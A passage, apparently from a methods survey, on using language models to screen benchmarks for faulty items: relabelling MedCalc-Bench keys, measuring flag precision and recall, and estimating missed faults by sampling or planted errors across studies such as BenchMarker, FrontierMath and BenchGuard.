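EpiQAL, CaptionQA and MMPCBench were new benchmarks, so their makers could discard a doubtful item and write another. Ye and colleagues applied a similar approach to an existing benchmark, MedCalc-Bench, and let models propose new answer keys. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical scores from patient notes. For the original keys, GPT-4 extracted the relevant values from each note and scripts did the calculations.

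The audit began with the step described under the first view, in which five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search flagged 279 of the 1,047 test cases (26.6%). Each copy received the note, the question, the answer key and the values GPT-4 had extracted. In one case, GPT-4 had recorded a patient's haemoglobin level as the level of albumin, a different blood protein, which gave a physically impossible albumin value. A physician picked seven flags in his own specialty and agreed with all of them.

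Five more copies of Gemini then calculated each score without seeing the original key. They could look up formulas, run code, and answer "unknown" if the note lacked necessary information. Ye and colleagues accepted a new label if at least four copies agreed, or if three agreed and another came very close. This produced 887 labels and left 160 cases undecided. The new label matched the original key in 601 cases, differed by more than 5% in 220, and was "unknown" in 66.

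The 286 disputed cases are 27.3% of the test set, close to the 26.6% that the first step flagged. The similarity is only weak confirmation, because the same model did both steps.

Three physicians then worked through 50 of the disputed cases, chosen from those where the two labels differed most. Each case went to one physician, who usually saw neither label. The physicians' answers matched the new label in 37 cases (74%) and the original label in 10 (20%). In at least three cases, they matched neither.

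The new labels were much better than the old keys, but about a quarter were still wrong by the physicians' standard. Ye and colleagues used the physicians' answers for those 50 cases. If they found the model had misapplied a scoring rule, they also corrected other cases that used that rule. The rest of the disputed cases kept the model's label. If a quarter of those 236 labels were also wrong, about 60 new keys would be wrong, minus any these corrections fixed.

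Some of the disputes had no single right answer. A patient's notes might cover several weeks without the question specifying which day to score. Medical guidelines also change. Older American guidance used a conversion factor of 12 for high doses of the opioid methadone, and the current factor is 4.7.

Other faults were in the code that calculated the keys. A separate audit, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), found and fixed more than 20 errors in the calculators. In one, the conversion factor for fentanyl patches was 0.13 instead of 2.4. An error like this can affect every question that uses the calculator, so an expert who checks one disputed case for each calculator could fix many keys at once.

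### What the corrected keys did for training

Developers also train models by rewarding answers that match a benchmark's key, so a model can learn wrong answers from a wrong key. Ye and colleagues tested this by training two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 cases from MedCalc-Bench's training set. The only difference was that they rewarded one copy for matching the original keys and the other for matching the new labels.

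Before training, both copies got 28% of the 50 physician-reviewed cases right. Late in training, the copy trained with the new labels averaged 51.9% and the other copy averaged 38.4%, a difference of 13.5 points. These cases probably exaggerate the effect, because they came from the cases where the two sets of labels differed most.

On the 887 test cases, the difference was 8.7 points. However, most of the test labels came from the same process as the new training labels, so a copy that had learned that process's mistakes would be marked correct for repeating them. On a medical exam benchmark and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench, the advantage was only about one point. The experiment is good evidence that the new labels were better for training than the old ones, even though many of the new labels were probably still wrong.

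### When automatic decisions are wrong

The three kinds of automatic decision do different harm when they are wrong, and a team needs to check each kind separately.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | What people should check |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | A faulty item stays in the benchmark | A large random sample of accepted items |
| Delete | The benchmark loses a sound item | A random sample of deleted items from each topic |
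| Relabel | A sound item gets a wrong key | Every new key if possible, or a sample solved without seeing either key |

An overall agreement rate can hide a serious problem with one type of decision. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in business workflows, models labelled each of an agent's turns as grounded or ungrounded. Two reviewers examined 60 turns with each label. Both confirmed all 60 "grounded" labels, but one confirmed only 32 of the "ungrounded" labels and the other only 30. Over all 120 turns, the automatic labels still agreed with the reviewers' final decisions 78% of the time.

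Wrongly accepting an item in an existing benchmark leaves the benchmark no worse than before. But there are usually many accepted items and few faults among them, so experts have to check a large sample to estimate the fault rate. If they find no faults in 300 randomly chosen items, the true rate could still be about 1%. Very small samples show almost nothing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) let a model close obvious cases if it reported a confidence of at least 0.85, a threshold based on five cases in which a second model had agreed with the first every time. The paper notes that this result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 57%.

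Deletion is easier to reverse, provided the team keeps the deleted items. Checking a random sample of 100 of them would estimate the share that are sound to within about ten percentage points. For a benchmark like MMPCBench, sampling each type of flaw separately would be better, since the models may have wrongly deleted many items of one type and few of another.

Relabelling can do the most damage, because it can turn a sound item into one that penalises correct answers. Users also have less reason to doubt a supposedly corrected key. Relabelling helps overall only if the new keys are right more often than the old ones on the items that change. In the MedCalc-Bench sample, the new keys were right in 37 cases and the old ones in 10. In Berriche and colleagues' cybersecurity audit, the models' shared answer was right in 238 cases and the original key in 653, so automatic relabelling would have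 spoiled nearly three keys for each one it fixed.

Relabelling is less risky when many of the original keys are wrong and the model rarely rejects a correct one. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked translations from two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic and found about 42% of them wrong. On one of the datasets, a model rejected only about 3% of the correct translations, so replacing the translations it rejected would have spoiled few correct ones.

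Brunello and colleagues then directed reviewers to the rejected translations first. Making 90% of the translations in that dataset correct required reviewing fewer than 20% of the items, whereas it required reviewing more than 76% without the model's guidance. For MedCalc-Bench, reviewing all 236 remaining disputed labels at fifteen minutes each would take 59 hours.

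## How often is a flag right?

The four views rest on different assumptions about how often a flag is right. If a screen raises 1,000 flags and an expert needs fifteen minutes for each, the review takes 250 hours. The experts spend 50 of those hours on sound items if 80% of the flags are right, and 200 if only 20% are. False flags can also make reviewers careless. Someone who has dismissed nine in a row may only glance at the tenth, even if it points to a real fault. But if nearly every flag were right, a team could remove flagged items with much less expert review, or none.

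A flag can also be correct even if the item needs no change, because some rule breaches do no harm. In MisleadQA, the reviewer kept 155 of the 266 flagged items, some of which may have contained harmless breaches. Precision therefore depends on whether a study counts all rule breaches or only the items that needed fixing.

### BenchMarker's three checks

The developers of *BenchMarker* compared models' verdicts with 8,042 human judgements. Their toolkit runs three checks on each multiple-choice item.

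The writing check applies the 19 rules from education research, with a separate prompt for each. For each rule, the model passes or fails the item, gives a short reason and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. Each prompt includes an instruction to pass borderline items. Running all 19 prompts costs about 2 cents an item with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 10 to 15 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The shortcut check looks for options that give away the answer. Suppose the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that can't see the question might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which would be a lucky guess. Or it might work out that the question is about recycling, and so have more or less answered it as intended. Three models therefore answer from the options alone and also guess the missing question. The toolkit flags the item only if the models find the right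 answer but not the right question. Because of this second condition, the toolkit flagged only 6% of the items in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, even though the models could answer 83% from the options alone.

The online check searches the web for the question and its answer, and a model decides whether the item itself appears in the results. A page that merely contains the relevant fact doesn't count.

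The human labels covered 229 items for the online check, 271 for the shortcut check, and 3,419 pairs of an AI benchmark item and a writing rule. The other 4,123 labels already existed and applied the same writing rules to university-level exams. For the new labels, one researcher judged every case and a second judged a sample of 50 for each check or rule. They agreed at least 84% of the time, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

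Flags from the online check were right 86% of the time, in a sample where 54% of the items were online. An expert can confirm such a flag quickly by opening the page. GPT-5 was the best judge of shortcuts, and its published scores imply that about three in four of its flags were right, in a sample where a little over a third of the items had a shortcut.

### The same judge at two base rates

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge of writing flaws in AI benchmarks, with an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 (precision and recall weighed equally) of 0.66. On the student exams, the same model's F1 dropped to 0.39, although its accuracy rose to 0.86. (A program that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of 0.93 there.)

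Violations made up 26% of the labels on AI benchmarks but only 7% to 8% on the exams, so the difference in results doesn't necessarily mean that the model is worse at judging exams. *BenchMarker* doesn't give the precision of the writing check, but accuracy, F1 and the base rate together determine it. The table shows approximate counts per 1,000 judgements.

| | AI benchmarks | Student exams |
|---|---:|---:|
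| Violations | 260 | 75 |
| Violations flagged | 175 | 45 |
| Violations missed | 85 | 30 |
| False positives | 95 | 110 |
| Precision | 65% | 29% |
| Recall | 67% | 60% |
| Share of sound cases flagged | 13% | 12% |

The model wrongly flagged about the same share of sound cases in both settings, and its recall was only slightly lower on the exams. Its precision was less than half as high on the exams, mainly because they had fewer violations to find. At a base rate of 7.5%, the recall and false-positive rate from the AI benchmarks would give a precision of about 30%, almost exactly the figure for the exams.

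The screen's flags are less often right on exams than on the AI benchmarks, but it saves more judgements per violation found there. Without the screen, a reviewer would make about thirteen judgements to find one violation in exams, and with it they need between three and four. On the AI benchmarks, the screen reduces the number from about four to one and a half.

The 26% also reflects how the developers chose the sample, so it isn't a natural base rate. They first ran GPT-5 over the benchmarks, then picked both flagged and unflagged items from each one so that rare flaws would appear in the sample. The toolkit's precision on a new benchmark could be quite different.

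### Which rules a model can judge

The appendix gives results for each rule, but only for Command R, an open-weight model from 2024. The results are Cohen's kappa scores, which measure agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Rule | Kappa | Rule | Kappa |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| No "none of the above" | 0.94 | No absolute terms | 0.36 |
| No "all of the above" | 0.82 | Clear language | 0.35 |
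| Numerical options in order | 0.74 | Options of similar length | 0.34 |
| No combined options ("A and B only") | 0.59 | One focused question | 0.31 |
| No negative questions | 0.59 | Exactly one best answer | 0.26 |
| No fill-in-the-blank questions | 0.47 | No vague terms | 0.22 |
| Plausible wrong options | 0.40 | Answer doesn't repeat the question's words | 0.16 |
| No logical cues to the answer | 0.38 | No unnecessary information | 0.13 |
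| Question states the whole problem | 0.37 | Answer doesn't combine parts of other options | 0.09 |
| Consistent grammar | 0.37 | | |

The model did best on three rules that a short script could check without it. The rule requiring exactly one best answer probably matters most for scoring, but agreement on it was low, with a kappa of only 0.26. Kappa depends on how common each flaw is, so small differences between rules mean little.

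For its own audits, the toolkit uses the model that did best on each rule, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the best-answer rule. Some evidence suggests that many of its flags are wrong too. The toolkit flagged about 10% of the MMLU items it sampled as having more than one correct option, but Gema and colleagues' experts estimated that only 6.49% of MMLU items have an error of any kind. Even if all of those errors were second correct options and the toolkit caught every one, only about two in three of its flags would be right. Many of the errors were wrong answer keys or unclear questions, so the true share is probably lower, unless the experts missed many second correct answers.

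Command R's kappa over all the writing rules was 0.37, but it rose to 0.67 on the 31% of judgements where the model gave its confidence as 10, so an expert could start with those flags. Qwen3-8B's confidence ratings didn't help in this way, as its kappa was 0.33 both overall and at full confidence. Combining models helped very little, as the best trio of open-weight models raised kappa from 0.376 to 0.391.

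These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But even with stronger models, the base rate still affects how often a flag is right, and some of the rules are matters of taste that people disagree about too.

### A parallel from translation

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) shows how much precision can depend on the seriousness of the alleged error. In the study, three models translated 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) then judged 3,000 of the translations by majority vote. Each judge saw the Pali text and an existing English translation, and rated the new translation as valid or as having a minor or major error.

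Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the same translations and found errors in 190. The panel had flagged 185 of those, a recall of 97.4%. But it had flagged 287 translations in total, so its precision was 64.5%.

| Panel's verdict | Translations | Metzger: valid | Metzger: minor error | Metzger: major error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Major error | 117 | 6 | 26 | 85 |
| Minor error | 170 | 96 | 69 | 5 |
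| Valid | 213 | 208 | 4 | 1 |

When the panel reported a major error, the translation had an error of some kind in 95% of cases, with only six false positives among 117 flags. When it reported a minor error, Metzger considered the translation valid more often than not. The minor flags included 96 valid translations and five major errors that the panel had underrated. A reviewer with limited time would therefore do well to check the major flags first.

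Screens of benchmark items could rate severity in the same way, for example by separating flags that would change the answer key from those that concern only style. But the 64.5% figure doesn't apply even to ordinary Pali translations. Metzger chose the 500 partly because they were difficult or disputed, and 38% of them had errors. The panel's labels suggest an error rate of about 12% for the whole collection. One person also decided which wordings were errors and which were legitimate variations.

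### Where false positives come from

Some false positives come from a rule that doesn't suit the benchmark. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the best ending for a passage, and its items break 44% of the 19 writing rules on average. One of those rules forbids questions in which an option completes an unfinished sentence, so a benchmark built on endings will often break it, even when the items are carefully written. Similarly, a benchmark that tests whether models can work with long texts will break the rule against unnecessary information. The toolkit's audit suggests that in seven of twelve benchmarks, more than 90% of the items break at least two rules, so the flags alone would do little to narrow down what experts should read. Before a full run, a team should remove rules that conflict with the benchmark's purpose. If one of the remaining rules flags most of the items in a trial batch,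 the team should check that rule first.

A model may also read an item too literally. For example, a strict reader could call the question "How many days are there in a year?" (key 365) ambiguous because leap years have 366 days, but hardly anyone would be misled. Some of the panel's false alarms over minor translation errors may have a similar cause, since an unusual wording can still be faithful to the Pali. One remedy is to require the model to write out the second reading and the answer it leads to, so that an expert can decide in a few seconds whether a competent person would read the question that way.

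If a question is too hard for the screening model, it may reach a wrong answer and flag a correct key. This probably explains many of the flags in Berriche and colleagues' cybersecurity audit, where the key was usually right. Metzger measured the effect of using weaker models directly in a second experiment. Models scored each translation from 0 to 100 without seeing the English reference, and the worst-scoring tenth went forward for review. The panel found errors in 87% of that tenth when the three stronger models did the scoring, and in 66% when the scorers were about as strong as the translators. This comparison favors the stronger scorers, because the same three models made up the panel. But they also did better against Metzger's own labels, by which 97% of their worst-scoring fifth of the 500 translations contained errors, compared with 85% for the weaker scorers.

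The screener should be at least as strong as the best models that will take the test and have the tools the problem requires, such as a calculator or a way to run code. Having the screener solve each item several times also helps. If its answers vary, "uncertain" is a better label than "wrong key".

Models can also flag correct answers when their training data is outdated. For example, a model that learned the old conversion factor for methadone would flag a key based on the current one. Web search helps only partly, because old guidance stays online. The item should state the date or edition of the applicable guideline, and the model should have to cite a source that matches it.

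The evidence for an answer may be somewhere the model can't access, such as an old paper behind a paywall or a contributor's unpublished experiment. A model that finds no support for the key may flag it as wrong, so a screen should record "no support found" separately from "wrong". Item writers can prevent many of these flags by attaching their sources.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

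In a 2025 dispute over the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the answers against published papers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

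*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes the audit, which covered 321 text-only questions and used an agent called Crow together with independent experts. Published research directly contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% or so were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence. Counting every answer without clear support as wrong would have given an error rate of about 50%.

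The benchmark's organisers, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), responded in a revised version of their paper. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post that quotes the response, repeats the earlier figures for expert disagreement of about 18%, or 25% if one objection is enough. The organisers argued that such disagreement is normal in difficult fields, noting that expert physicians often disagree about complex health topics. They also considered the one-objection rule close to FutureHouse's, which would explain part of the gap.

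FutureHouse's 29% is the share of answers that the literature contradicts, while the organisers' 18% is the share that experts disagree with. These can differ because a correct answer may conflict with one paper, and experts may all accept a wrong answer if they haven't read the paper that refutes it. The organisers also included health questions, so the two sets of questions were different.

A later check gives some support to the higher figure. Zhai and colleagues found wrong answers in 38.2% of the biology and medicine items that failed their first stage. About three-quarters of all items in the benchmark failed that stage. If the same share of biology and medicine items failed, about 28% of all answers in those subjects were wrong. This rough estimate includes questions with images, which FutureHouse left out. In chemistry, 67.3% of the items that failed had valid answers, so by the same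 reasoning at most about 24% of all chemistry answers were wrong or uncertain.

None of this shows how often the agent's flags were right. To work that out, readers would need a published list of the questions Crow flagged before expert review, with the experts' verdict on each. An error rate for the whole set can be accurate even if the agent wrongly flagged many sound answers and the experts cleared them.

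### Precision across studies

The next table compares the precision of flags in the main studies so far. The two figures for *BenchMarker*'s writing check come from the calculation above.

| Study | Flags checked | What counted as a correct flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Gema and colleagues | All flags from Claude 3 Opus | Experts had found an error | About 15% |
| Berriche and colleagues | Most flags | GPT-5.4 found the key wrong and the models' answer right | 24% |
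| Gaben and colleagues | All flags | Experts changed the item | 24% |
| *BenchMarker*, student exams | All flags on labelled items | Human label showed a breach of the rule | About 29% |
| MisleadQA | All flags | One reviewer excluded the item or held it back | 42% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | All or a sample, by dataset | Fewer than three of five crowd workers saw the given label | 51% on average |
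| Metzger | All flags on a selected sample | One expert found a translation error | 64.5% |
| *BenchMarker*, AI benchmarks | All flags on labelled items | Human label showed a breach of the rule | About 65% |
| Land and Bikel | All flags | GPT-5.4 found the item mislabelled or subjective | 81% |
| Truong and colleagues | Top 50 in the best of nine benchmarks | Reviewers found a real fault | 84% |
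| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | All flags | Engineers judged the task broken | 87% |

These figures can't be usefully averaged because the studies measured different things. Truong and colleagues' number covers only the top of a ranked list. Land and Bikel counted subjective items as correct flags, while Berriche and colleagues counted only answer keys that were wrong in a particular way. The base rates also ranged from a few percent to more than a quarter. Precision depends, too, on who or what confirmed the flags. A study that accepts a single expert's verdict will tend to report higher precision than one that requires several experts to agree, as the organisers' two rates for Humanity's Last Exam suggest.

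The table suggests that flags are more reliable when the screen has more information. OpenAI's filter could read the tests and the models' attempts as well as the task description, and Land and Bikel had answers from 114 models. The lowest figure comes from a 2024 model that had only the item and some paragraphs from Wikipedia. But the benchmarks differ so much that this comparison is weak evidence that the extra information made the flags more reliable.

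A team needs to measure its own precision, which it can do by having experts review 50 randomly chosen flags before the rest. If half are right, the true figure is probably between 36% and 64%, which is precise enough to plan the remaining hours. The experts should also record which criterion raised each flag, because a screen with an overall precision of 40% may have one criterion that is almost always right and another that is almost always wrong. The team can then reword or drop the unreliable criterion before reviewing the other flags.

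## What do screens miss, and how can the misses be counted?

Experts read only the items that the screen flags, so they see every false positive but none of the faulty items that the screen passes. A team can therefore finish its review knowing how many flags were wrong but not how many faulty items remain.

A low number of flags is poor evidence that a benchmark is sound, since a weak screen raises few flags even on a faulty one. Models' scores can be just as hard to interpret, because when a strong model gets a faulty item wrong, people tend to blame the model or the difficulty of the question. To count the misses, a team has to have unflagged items reviewed or test the screen on known faults.

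### FrontierMath: from 1 in 20 to 42%

Expert reviewers miss faults too. Epoch AI, a research group, runs the FrontierMath benchmark with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and some take days. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, report that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Second reviews of a random subsample then found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

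For more than a year, Epoch AI had little reason to doubt this figure. Its October 2025 analysis, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, gives the original estimate as 7% and mentions known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. The calculations allow for an error rate of 10% as a precaution.

On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced on its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on June 12. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. The table is based on the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

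| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share affected | Version 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

The final share was about eight times the 2024 estimate. Some of the gap may come from differences in what each review counted as an error, and the benchmark had also grown since 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that all scores were higher on the corrected version, with similar rankings.

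The second reviewers probably overlooked many of these errors, perhaps partly because the answers are often huge numbers or complicated expressions, so that models can't guess them. A mistake in the working produces a wrong answer that looks as plausible as the right one, and a reviewer would have to redo the calculation to notice.

The AI-assisted review also missed some faults, at least at first. A third of 350 is about 117, but Epoch AI eventually corrected or removed 147 problems. Even if every early flag was right, those flags covered at most about 80% of the faulty problems. If nine in ten were right, they covered about 72%. (The review was still under way in May, so the models may have flagged more problems later.)

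Epoch AI disclosed the size of the correction but little about the method. Its notices omit the names of the models, the prompts, the number of false flags, and whether mathematicians checked the problems that the models hadn't flagged. If nobody checked those problems, the true share of faulty ones could be higher than 42%.

The hidden faults probably affected what people concluded about the models. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. After allowing for errors, the analysis estimated that about 20% of the problems were beyond the models of the time. Yet the audit later found errors in 43% of the problems in these tiers, so about as many problems were faulty as were unsolved. The overlap between the two groups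 isn't public. But a model is very unlikely to match a wrong answer key on a problem like these, so many of the problems that seemed too hard may have had wrong keys.

### BenchGuard and 24 known issues

To measure a screen's recall, a team needs a list of faults that someone else has found. Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard, their tool for auditing agent benchmarks, against such a list from BIXBench, a set of data-analysis tasks in biology. Experts had re-reviewed 50 of the tasks and revised the question, the answer or both in 17. Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues, then had five models audit all 50 tasks.

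A language model compared the findings with the list. It counted a finding that identified the same cause as the experts as an exact match, and one that only pointed to the right area as a partial match. Tu and colleagues manually checked the exact matches behind their main result.

| Model | Findings | Exact matches (of 24) | Exact recall | Exact or partial matches (of 24) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
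| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 | 13 | 54% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 102 | 12 | 50% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 114 | 11 | 46% | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 9 | 38% | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 8 | 33% | 14 |
| Any of the five | 383 | 20 | 83% | 23 |

The best single model missed almost half of the issues by the strict standard, but the five models together missed only four. For five of the 20 issues they found, only one model had an exact match. Requiring at least three models to agree would have reduced the number found from 20 to 11.

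Gemini 3.0 Flash pointed to the right area for 23 issues but gave the right cause for only 11. A partial match may still lead an expert to the fault if they examine that part of the task carefully, but an expert who checks only the stated reason may dismiss the flag.

All five models completely missed only one issue, a question that asked for a "frequency ratio" without defining it. The experts clarified the term as the proportion of a particular strain. The other three issues without an exact match involved conventions of the field. For example, one question asked for "KEGG enrichment", which can refer to either of two statistical methods. When Tu and colleagues added summaries of an agent's attempts at the tasks, at least one model explained this ambiguity correctly, and the total rose to 21. With the summaries, exact recall rose from 46% to 67% for Gemini 3.0 Flash but fell slightly for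 Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The experts' list was also incomplete. In one task, the reference program drops two samples, but the instruction doesn't mention this. All five models flagged the omission, which the experts had not. Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 findings that matched nothing on the list and judged that 24 pointed to strong possible inconsistencies. After removing duplicates, they were left with five problems.

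The list also covers a narrow range of faults. Of the 24 issues, 21 were omissions or ambiguities in the question and three were errors in the reference solution. None concerned the evaluation script or the computing environment, so the 83% doesn't measure how often models miss faults there.

The five models did better on ScienceAgentBench, another benchmark of scientific tasks. They found 11 of 12 known faults, or all 12 when they could also read agents' programs. But BenchGuard's own audit had found those 12 faults, and the benchmark's authors confirmed them afterwards. The list excludes any fault the audit missed, so the result isn't an independent measure of recall.

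### Faults that reading doesn't reveal

Adding more models to a screen won't help if they don't check the broken part of the item. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules to particular cases, such as tax forms or workplace procedures. Xiao and Cai ran the benchmarks' programs, compared them with the source documents and tested graders on responses they wrote themselves.

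The grader for a set of tax questions in LegalBench had two faults. It deleted any decimal point before reading an amount, so it read \$259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected the answer, although the key was \$259,487. It also rejected every answer of zero when zero was correct. After Xiao and Cai fixed both faults and regraded the same responses, the number accepted for each of three models rose from 8 or 9 of 96 to between 87 and 91.

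Another benchmark, RuleArena Tax, computes its answer keys with a program. The tax form requires a negative subtotal to be entered as zero, but the program leaves it negative. In one case, a subtotal of −\$1,090 turned a tax bill of \$703 into a refund of \$387. The error changed 27 of the 300 keys. Rerunning the program wouldn't expose the error, because it would give the same wrong numbers, so an auditor has to compare the program with the form line by line.

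Two errors can also cancel out. A reference program in DeonticBench, a benchmark of legal rules, should count one \$2,000 allowance for a taxpayer and one for her dependent father. Instead, it counts the father twice and omits the taxpayer. The total is still \$4,000, so checking only the final answer doesn't reveal the errors. The program could give a wrong answer in other cases, and anyone who uses it to train or explain a model would pass on the mistake.

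Some graders were too lenient. One task in WorkArena++, a benchmark of office work, allows at most one hour between scheduled requests, but its grader accepts gaps of up to 24 hours. A task in TheAgentCompany requires an agent to tell managers what equipment will cost and whether their budgets will cover it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that gave the right totals but the opposite answer about the budget, and the grader gave the replies full marks.

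Some faults are visible only when items are compared. PolicyGuardBench tests whether models can tell if a series of actions violates a policy. It contains 279 groups of items with identical inputs but conflicting answers, 780 items in all. In the test portion of a stricter release, any model that gives the same answer to the same input must be marked wrong on at least 61 items.

Xiao and Cai chose which cases to examine closely and had no domain experts, so their audit can't show how common such faults are. They also warn that an item they did not flag may still be wrong.

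### Fewer flags than novices or experts

Models may also overlook problems that are visible in the text. *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 118 draft survey questions, using a checklist that requires 27 yes-or-no decisions for each question. Survey questions have no answer key, but the checklist covers several faults that also matter in benchmarks, such as vague wording, undefined terms and overlapping options.

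GPT-4 flagged an average of 3.5 problems per question. The students who wrote the questions flagged 6.3, even though they were judging their own work, and an expert flagged 12.1. On a subset of 30 questions, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 6.1, close to the novices' average of 6.5. Three experts averaged 9.7 on the same subset, with individual averages from 7.3 to 11.3.

Some of the experts' extra flags may have been trivial or wrong, and Roberts and colleagues don't treat any expert's verdicts as the truth. So the study shows that the models flagged less, but it can't measure their recall.

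The gap varies by type of problem, which suggests that GPT-4 was not simply more cautious about everything. It flagged more problems with how a question reads than the students did (19% of the possible flags, compared with 13%). But on sensitive content it raised only 8% of the possible flags, compared with 28% for the students and 46% for the expert. Whether content is sensitive depends on how a person will feel about the question, which may be harder to judge from the wording. The prompt also contained no examples of faulty questions, and adding some might have helped.

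### Sampling the items that no screen flagged

The most direct way to count misses is to have experts review a random sample of the items that the screen passed. The share of faulty items in the sample is an estimate of the share among all unflagged items. For the one fault in 150 items that the audit of MisleadQA found, the upper limit is about 3.7%, because at that rate a sample of 150 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing so few faults. The upper limit $u$ is the solution of

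$$(1-u)^{150}+150\,u\,(1-u)^{149}=0.025.$$

The first term is the chance of finding no faults, and the second is the chance of finding exactly one. The next table gives the upper limit for other sample sizes.

| Items reviewed | Upper limit if no faults found | Upper limit if one fault found |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 7.1% | 10.6% |
| 150 | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1.1% |

Even a low fault rate among unflagged items can mean many misses, because most items are usually unflagged. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, the screen passed 8,580, of which 120 were faulty. A sample of 150 of these would contain about two faulty items on average, and none about 12% of the time. If the experts found two, the best estimate would be 114 misses. With 480 confirmed faults among the flagged items, that gives a recall of 81%. But the sample would also be compatible with anything from 14 to about 400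 misses, which puts recall between 54% and 97%.

A team can learn more from the same amount of reading if it samples doubtful items more heavily. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used this approach on claims in medical answers, and it would work equally well for benchmark items. One model had checked each claim against European heart guidelines. To find out how many wrong claims it had accepted, they worked in four steps:

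1. They took a sample of 300 accepted claims.
2. A stronger model judged the same claims again and disputed 11 of them.
3. A medical expert reviewed all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict.
4. They weighted each group's error rate by the group's share of the 300 claims.

The expert found errors in 3 of the 11 disputed claims and 2 of the 89 others. The estimated miss rate is therefore

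$$\frac{11}{300}\times\frac{3}{11}+\frac{289}{300}\times\frac{2}{89}\approx 3.2\%.$$

The unweighted rate is 5 in 100, which is too high because the expert read every disputed claim but less than a third of the others. The 95% interval for the weighted rate is 0.7% to 6.7%. Across all 14,274 accepted claims, the weighted rate implies about 450 errors, with an interval of 95 to 963.

Disputed claims were wrong about twelve times as often as undisputed ones, so the second model helped locate the misses. But the undisputed group was so much larger that it accounts for about two-thirds of the estimated errors, all of which a team would miss if it reviewed only disputed items. For one of the two errors that the expert found in the undisputed group, the second model had answered "unverifiable", which Masimov and colleagues counted as acceptance. For a benchmark, it would make sense to put "uncertain"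 verdicts in the heavily sampled group.

Sampling can count only the faults that reviewers can see. FrontierMath's second reviews also covered a random subsample, so the low estimate in 2024 probably had more to do with how hard the errors were to spot than with which problems were reviewed. With a small sample, experts have time to solve each item themselves and run the grader on several correct answers, even when the whole benchmark is too large for that.

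### Planting known errors

A team can also test a screen by planting faults. It takes items that experts have confirmed as sound and damages a copy of each, for example by changing the key to a wrong option, deleting a necessary assumption or editing a wrong option so that it becomes correct. It then mixes the damaged copies with other items and runs the screen. The share of damaged copies that the screen flags for the right reason is an estimate of its recall. The team should also screen the originals, because if the screen flags both versions, the planted fault may not be the cause.

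Suppose the screen catches 32 of 40 planted faults. Its estimated recall is 80%, although with so few planted faults the true figure could be from about 64% to 91%. If the same screen has led experts to 60 real faults in the benchmark, the estimated total is 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75, so about 15 remain.

Measured recall depends on the mix of planted faults. Suppose the 40 planted faults were 20 changed keys and 20 missing assumptions, and the screen caught 19 of the changed keys and 11 of the missing assumptions. Overall recall is 75%. But if three-quarters of the real faults in the benchmark are missing assumptions, the expected recall is $0.25\times95\%+0.75\times55\%=65\%$. It's therefore worth planting enough faults of each type to estimate recall for each type separately.

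Planted faults are often easier to find than real ones. A randomly chosen wrong key may be obviously wrong, while a real error may come from a mistake that other experts would also make. Recall estimated from planted faults will then be too high, and the estimated number of misses will be too low.

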